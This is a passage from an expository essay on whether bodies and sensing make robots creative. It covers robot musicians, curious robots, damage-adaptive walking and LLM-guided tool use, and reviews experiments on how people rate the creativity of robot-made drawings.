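In *Alter-Art* (Park, Bordini and colleagues, 2026), the feedback loop runs entirely through a human artist, who wears a headset, sees through the robot's cameras, feels some of what its hands touch and controls its movements. The artists interviewed soon felt present in the robot's body, and its physical limits affected what they made. This supports the view that a body shapes creative work, although the creators were humans who already had bodies of their own.

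### A robot that improvises with a pianist

Shimon is a robot with four arms that plays the marimba, built by Gil Weinberg's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2011 Guy Hoffman and Weinberg described how it improvised with a pianist. The loop resembles the painters' loop, except that there is no target:

1. An electronic keyboard sends the pianist's notes to the software.
2. The software estimates the beat and the harmony.
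3. It chooses a musical gesture that fits. Depending on the part of the performance, this might be an answer to the pianist's phrase or an accompaniment to it.
4. The arms start moving early, because they need time to reach the right bars by the beat.
5. The pianist hears the result and plays something else, which gives the software new notes to respond to.

The programmers decided what counts as fitting, and Shimon doesn't revise that. But neither they nor the pianist specified how the duet should turn out, so feedback isn't correcting the music towards a known answer, and a success rate would make little sense. Feedback makes the performance different in kind because it lets Shimon reply to the pianist. A robot that couldn't receive the pianist's notes could only play a solo at the same time.

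It is less clear that this depends on *sensing* as most people understand it. The keyboard sends notes as symbols, much as a computer keyboard sends letters, and a program without arms could respond to them through a loudspeaker. In 2017 Weinberg's group had Shimon perform pieces that a neural network had composed after training on nearly 5,000 songs. The network needed a few opening bars but no live partner. So Shimon's software can produce new music without feedback, but it needs feedback to respond to another player.

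In one experiment, Hoffman and Weinberg removed a sense from the human rather than the robot. Musicians tried to play in time with the robot Shimon, sometimes without seeing it. Seeing the robot helped when its timing was hard to predict, but hearing it was enough when the beat was steady. The robot's arms therefore gave the musicians useful information, which is a reason to build a robot musician even if the arms do nothing for its own musical ideas.

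### Robots that look for something new

Rob Saunders and colleagues built robots whose goals depend on what they have sensed. *Curious Whispers* (2010) is a group of small mobile robots that use loudspeakers and microphones to play short tunes and listen to each other. Guckelsberger and colleagues classify it as both physically and historically embodied, because the robots' past encounters affect what they do next.

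When a robot hears a tune, it compares the tune with those it has already heard. One that is very familiar is boring, and one that is unlike anything before is too strange to be interesting. A simple formula with this shape is

$$I(n) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(n-a)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(n-b)}}, \qquad a<b,$$

where $n$ is how new the tune is to the robot. The first term rewards novelty and the second penalises too much of it. With $k=10$, $a=0.3$ and $b=0.7$, a tune with a novelty of 0.1 or 0.9 scores about 0.12, while one at 0.5 scores 0.76. If a tune is interesting enough, the robot plays variations on it. As it becomes familiar, its score falls, and the robot becomes interested in something else.

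In this system, feedback changes the goal in a way it doesn't in e-David or FRIDA. Nobody tells the robot which tune to pursue, and two robots with the same program can pursue different tunes because they have heard different things. Without hearing anything, a robot would have no basis for rating one tune as more interesting than another. However, the formula stays the same. The robots always favor something moderately new because Saunders and colleagues designed them to, so they don't meet Cohen's standard.

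This kind of curiosity doesn't require microphones either. In earlier work with John Gero, Saunders used similar rules for software agents that exchanged computer-generated images. Those agents also lost interest in familiar images and ignored ones that were too strange. Microphones give the robots access to things outside the program, including visitors, who can join in with a small synthesiser. This might make the robots' tunes more varied, which could be tested by letting a second group of robots hear only a recording of the first group's music.

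### Walking on a broken leg

In practical invention, it is much easier to tell whether something works. The self-modelling robot described earlier found a new gait after losing a leg by first working out what had changed in its body. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret described a six-legged robot that skips the diagnosis:

1. Before any damage, a computer simulates an intact robot and searches for ways to walk. It stores about 13,000, which differ in how much each leg touches the ground, along with the speed it expects from each.
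2. When the real robot slows down because of damage, it tries the gait with the highest expected speed.
3. It uses a camera to measure how far it gets.
4. If the gait disappoints, the software lowers its expectations for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones.
5. It tries the gait that now looks best, and stops once one of its trials has reached at least 90% of the highest speed it still expects from any gait.

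Suppose the fastest trial so far reached 0.22 metres per second and the highest speed predicted for the remaining options is 0.24. The robot stops searching and uses its fastest option so far, because 0.22 is more than 90 per cent of 0.24, which is 0.216.

The robot recovered from five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, usually in under two minutes. A robot arm using the same method coped with 14 kinds of joint damage. Cully and colleagues also had the damaged robot use a standard gait designed for an intact one, and the gaits it found by trial were several times faster. This is one of the clearest comparisons available between a machine that adjusts to its results and one that does not.

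The computer found all the gaits beforehand, in simulation, so feedback didn't invent them. The researchers had expected no solution for a robot whose feet never touch the ground, but the search found that it could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. That discovery is a better candidate for creativity than anything the robot did after its injury, and it involved no physical sensors. The robot's trials showed which of the stored gaits would work with a broken leg. The simulation couldn't have shown this because it had only modelled an intact robot.

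### Using a surfboard as a bridge

In 2023 Mengdi Xu, Peide Huang and colleagues asked whether a language model could get robots to use objects in unusual ways. Their system, RoboTool, gave GPT-4 a written description of the task, the robot's limits, and the sizes and positions of nearby objects. When a gap between two sofas was too wide for a four-legged robot to cross, the robot pushed a surfboard across as a bridge. A robot arm used a hammer to pull a milk carton within reach. The arm also joined magnetic blocks into a stick to press a distant button.

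RoboTool uses GPT-4 in four stages. The first identifies the relevant facts, such as the width of the gap, the second makes a plan, the third calculates positions, and the fourth writes the code that controls the robot. When the gap was small enough to step over, the system did not use the surfboard. A program that merely associated gaps with bridges would have used it anyway, so this is some evidence that RoboTool took account of why the robot needed a bridge.

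GPT-4 suggested using the surfboard as a bridge. It had learned from text that surfboards are long, flat and stiff, so neither it nor the robot had to handle one first. It used the measurements to determine whether this surfboard would reach across this gap, but a person or another program could have supplied them. The robot's motors and lower-level controllers pushed the surfboard.

Xu, Huang and colleagues tested what each stage contributed by removing it. Without the first stage, the system was more likely to choose the wrong tool or none, and without the third it made more errors with positions. These tests show which parts of the written reasoning mattered, but not what feedback contributed, because GPT-4 wrote the whole program before the robot moved. If the surfboard had slid off the sofa, the system would not have looked for a better bridge.

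VLMgineer, a 2025 system by George Jiayuan Gao and colleagues, learns from failed attempts. A vision-language model designs a new tool and a way of using it, and a simulator tests and scores the design. The model then modifies and combines the best designs. The resulting tools outperformed some ordinary household tools, as well as tools the model had designed to human specifications. The feedback that improved the designs came from simulated physics, so the result is stronger evidence for the importance of trial and error than for that of a robot's own senses.

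### Turning the feedback off

The best test of feedback would leave a robot's hardware, software and number of attempts unchanged and replace only its new readings with old ones. Few of these projects did anything like that, and each would need a slightly different version:

| System | What the researchers compared | What would isolate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| e-David, whole paintings | Flat and crimped paper, both with the camera on | Crimped paper with the camera on and off |
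| FRIDA | How far the plan drifted with and without replanning | Blind ratings of many paintings made both ways |
| CoBrush | The full system and a single turn without its planner | Equal turns and the same planner, but only the first photograph |
| Robot painting with artists | A human partner and an unresponsive robot | A responsive robot and an unresponsive one |
| Shimon | Musicians who could or couldn't see the robot | Live notes and notes from an earlier performance |
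| *Curious Whispers* | No comparison of this kind | Live neighbours and a recording of them |
| Cully and colleagues' robot | A gait found by trial and a standard gait | The same number of trials, with speeds from another robot's trials |
| RoboTool | Versions with a reasoning stage removed | The same task with and without a chance to replan after a failure |

The test with artists would be among the easiest to run, because Cocchella and colleagues' robot already replays its strokes and FRIDA's software can replan from a photograph. If the artists didn't know which version they were painting with, we could tell from their reports whether they wanted a partner that could see the canvas or just one that did things they wouldn't have done.

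## Whether people judge machines with bodies more creative

A body might make a machine more creative, or it might only make people think so. Someone who watches a robot arm sketch a plant may give it credit they would not give a printer for the same sketch. Linkola, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?*, explain that these effects are hard to separate because a different body normally changes how a machine works and what it makes. If people rate it as more creative, they may be right. To measure how a body affects people's opinions, researchers have to keep the creative process the same and change only the body, or how much of it people can see.

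### Watching a robot draw

Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues (2025), in *From Product to Producer*, ran an experiment of this kind with 60 people. They told the participants that robots had made some still-life drawings on their own. Each participant then rated two drawings at each of three stages:

1. **Product.** The participant saw a finished drawing and a photograph of the objects in it.
2. **Process.** The participant also watched a video of the lines appearing on the page. The researchers had filmed it from under a transparent table, so the robot was out of sight.
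3. **Producer.** The researchers took away a folding screen, and the participant watched a robot make the drawing.

The stages add up three of the four perspectives on creativity described earlier. At each stage, one drawing came from a plotter, a simple machine that slides a pen over the page, and the other from a white robot arm with six joints. The average ratings for creativity, from 0 to 100, were:

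| What people had seen | Plotter | Robot arm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawing | 49.47 | 47.12 | 48.29 |
| The drawing and the process | 53.72 | 51.85 | 52.78 |
| The drawing, the process and the robot | 59.90 | 57.15 | 58.53 |

The total rise of about 10 points is roughly half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. Pennanen and colleagues report the size of each effect as partial eta squared,

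$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}},$$

where $SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation in ratings that goes with the stage and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation left unexplained. It was 0.18 for the three stages together, which researchers conventionally call large. It was 0.08 for adding the process and 0.12 for adding the robot, and both steps were statistically significant.

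The drawings could not have caused the rise, because a human artist had made all of them. The artist, commissioned by Pennanen and colleagues, used a tablet to draw arrangements of a plant, a toy animal and two pieces of fruit, spending about five minutes on each. The robots repeated the artist's lines in the same order, with the same type of pen and paper. In a pre-study, 30 other people rated 18 of the drawings, and the researchers chose ones with similar ratings for the main experiment. The researchers also varied which drawings appeared at which stage.

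Some of the rise may have come from the order of the stages, which was the same for everyone. Pennanen and colleagues fixed the order because participants could not forget a robot they had already seen, but this gave participants more practice before they saw one. Participants also spent longer on the later drawings, since a robot took several minutes to finish. Earlier experiments by Kruger and colleagues found that people value a painting more if they are told it took more time and effort, so people might rate a robot more highly simply because they see it work slowly.

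The researchers asked how creative "what you observe" was, which by the last stage included a robot at work. A participant could therefore have given a higher rating without finding the drawing itself more creative.

The robot's shape made no significant difference to creativity scores (p = 0.059). The plotter scored 2.3 points higher on average, but it was already ahead by about that much when people had seen only the drawings and didn't know which robot had made each one. The gap is therefore more likely to come from slight differences in the lines than from opinions about the robots' bodies. Participants found the arm more lifelike and likeable than the plotter, but not more creative.

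### Reading about a robot

Pennanen and colleagues' experiment compared seeing a robot with not seeing it. Participants knew from the start that robots had made the drawings, so there was no condition without a body. Moruzzi (2022), in *The (Artificial) Physicality of Creativity*, compared a robot with software, but participants only read about them. In an online survey, 161 people each read two short scenarios, one about painting a canvas and the other about discovering a vaccine. The painter or scientist was a person, an AI or a team, and the AI was either a computer program or a robot with arms.

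Moruzzi expected the robot to seem more creative. Across both scenarios, describing the AI as a robot instead of software lowered its rating by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.54). The standard error was 0.30, so the result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a large benefit from the word "robot" but not a small one.

AIs scored 0.98 points lower than humans, a statistically significant difference. A team of two humans also scored 0.68 points lower than one human working alone, even though both team members have bodies. Perhaps people imagine a creative person as working alone and give lower scores to anything that doesn't fit this picture.

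The participants' comments suggest that a body may matter more when a machine works with a person. Several people described a human and a robot painting together as collaborators, but they tended to give the human the credit when the partner was software. Nothing similar appeared in comments about the vaccine, and Moruzzi acknowledges that the sample was small. The comments are a good reason to run another experiment, but they don't outweigh the ratings.

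### Videos of two human artists

Moruzzi and Herman (2024), in *Perceptions of Embodiment and Creativity in Human-Technology Co-Creation*, found that people who rated a piece as more "embodied" also tended to rate it as more creative, though the artists in the study were human. They showed 500 people two videos, each under a minute long. In one, an illustrator drew doodles by hand on a tablet. In the other, an artist wrote code on a laptop, and the code controlled a plotter that drew shapes on paper. The two ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.65 for the coding video and 0.64 for the drawing video.

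A correlation of 0.65 means that one set of ratings accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other. It doesn't show that seeing a body made people think the work was more creative. Participants may have given a video they liked high marks for everything, or some may have given higher ratings in general than others. Moruzzi and Herman deliberately left "embodiment" undefined, so participants who weren't sure what it meant may have treated it as a general compliment. Moruzzi and Herman go further than their evidence when they conclude that perceived embodiment influences how creative a piece seems, although they warn that correlation does not imply causation.

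Viewers rated the drawing as more creative than the coding, even though they rated the coding process as more original and more surprising, and its outcome as more valuable. Boden defines creativity as new, surprising and valuable, so by her definition the coding should have been rated as more creative. Viewers also rated the drawing as more embodied, although the coding video was the one that showed a machine moving a pen across paper. The largest difference was in how human the process seemed, at 3.29 for the drawing and 1.58 for the coding. These viewers may therefore have taken "embodied" to mean something like "done by a human hand", in which case the study provides little evidence about robots.

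### Why the results differ

Pennanen and colleagues suggest that people react more strongly to watching a robot work than to imagining one. This is plausible, and a survey in which Moruzzi extended the 2022 study supports it indirectly, because some participants felt they couldn't judge a painter's creativity without seeing the painting. But the studies may not conflict. Moruzzi tested whether having a body makes a machine seem more creative, while Pennanen and colleagues tested whether seeing a machine at work makes it seem more creative to people who already believe it has a body. Seeing the machine work could have this effect even if having a body doesn't.

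Watching a robot move doesn't always lead people to judge it more creative. *Human–robot creative interactions* (2022) describes an online experiment in which 239 people watched a small humanoid robot tell the story of the Ugly Duckling. The robot either stood still or gestured, and the duckling grew into either a swan or a flying dinosaur. People found the gesturing robot more lifelike and more likeable, but the robot's average creativity rating was between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 in all four versions.

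One likely reason the gestures didn't raise the ratings is that they had nothing to do with the story. The researchers took them from the robot's standard set of movements and did not match them to the words. Pennanen and colleagues' videos, by contrast, showed the lines of the drawing as they were made. Ratings may rise because people see how something is made, rather than because they see a body move. Another possible reason is that each person in the storytelling experiment saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. The dinosaur ending, which the researchers had written to be creative, didn't raise the ratings either, so the questionnaire may not have been very sensitive.

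### What a high rating is evidence of

At the last stage of Pennanen and colleagues' experiment, the researchers showed participants a camera pointing at a real arrangement of objects and told them that the robot used it to observe the arrangement and then drew its own interpretation. The robot was actually following a script and used no AI. Linkola and colleagues point out that a replaying robot must run open loop, so nothing in front of the camera could have affected the drawing. Yet participants gave their highest ratings at this stage. Only two voiced even vague suspicions about the AI, and some took the arm's pauses between commands as a sign that it was thinking.

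The ratings rose by 10 points even though the machine could do nothing more than before, so people's impressions are weak evidence that a robot is creative, and even weaker evidence that sensing made it so. In Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative?*, Christian Guckelsberger, the study's senior author, questions whether it is good to add features that make a system seem more creative without improving its performance. Guckelsberger says such features might help keep people engaged when they create something with a machine, but warns that they could also deceive people about what it can do.

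Chamberlain, Mullin and colleagues (2018), in *Putting the Art in Artificial*, studied an installation by the artist Patrick Tresset in which five robots sketched visitors' portraits. The robots seemed to look up at the sitter and check their progress on the paper. These movements were for show, because each drawing was based on a single photograph taken at the start. People who saw the robots at work valued the drawings more than people who saw only the drawings and read that a robot had made them.

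This comparison is less well controlled than Pennanen and colleagues' because the groups were so different. *Putting the Art in Artificial* reports that 57 of the 145 people who saw the robots were keen on art by the researchers' measure, compared with 1 of the 97 who only read about them. Many of the first group had also had the chance to sit for a portrait. The first group valued the drawings more, but Pennanen and colleagues note that these people did not credit the robots with creativity.

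People's impressions of a machine can also lead them to underrate its creativity. In experiments in *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, participants rated short poems and oil paintings as less creative when they believed AI had made them, whether or not it had. They were worse than chance at telling which ones AI had made. People may therefore rate a robot artist lower because it is a machine and higher because it is interesting to watch, so their ratings would be weak evidence of how good its drawings are and even weaker evidence of how it made them.

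### Whether the audience decides

Some researchers reject an assumption behind all this, that there is a fact about a machine's creativity for people to get right or wrong. *The Lovelace Effect* (Natale and Henrickson, 2022) examines when people see a machine's behaviour as original and creative, which it calls the Lovelace effect. The name refers to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who wrote that the Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", a remark usually quoted as an objection to creative machines. Natale and Henrickson argue that a computer's creativity always results from people applying their own definitions to what it produces, so it can be defined only in relation to an audience. In an article about the robot artist Ai-Da, Henrickson and Natale (2022) compare the way people talk about a machine's output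 to the frames around Ai-Da's paintings, since audiences use both to judge whether they are looking at art.

There is a good argument for a moderate version of this view. If creativity requires value and surprise, a work has to be valuable and surprising to somebody. Psychologists often measure creativity in a way that fits this idea. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, judges rate a work using their own idea of creativity. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) calls this a common assessment, and Pennanen and colleagues adapted it. On the audience view, the judges' ratings are both evidence of a work's creativity and part of what makes it creative.

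One difficulty is that audiences change their minds about what is creative. The online psychology textbook publisher Noba gives the examples of Emily Dickinson, Vincent van Gogh and Gregor Mendel, whose creativity was recognized only after they died. It would be odd to say that Dickinson's poems became creative only when people recognized them as such. Audiences also disagree with each other. In Pennanen and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of using AI gave lower ratings, and people with more experience of robots gave higher ones.

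A defender of the audience view can reply that only a well-informed audience counts, or only the audience that eventually forms. That answers the objection about Dickinson, but it also rules out Pennanen and colleagues' participants, who had false beliefs about who made the drawings. An informed audience would want to know whether the camera was in use and whether the robot could have drawn anything else. Its verdict would then depend on the same facts about the machine that someone who rejects the audience view would look for.

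Natale and Henrickson's stronger view avoids this, because it doesn't require the audience to be right about anything. But it implies that the robots became more creative when the researchers took away the screen. Anyone who accepts this can say that a body makes a machine more creative, as long as people can watch it work. The machine would not need to sense anything, since an unplugged camera could impress the audience just as much.
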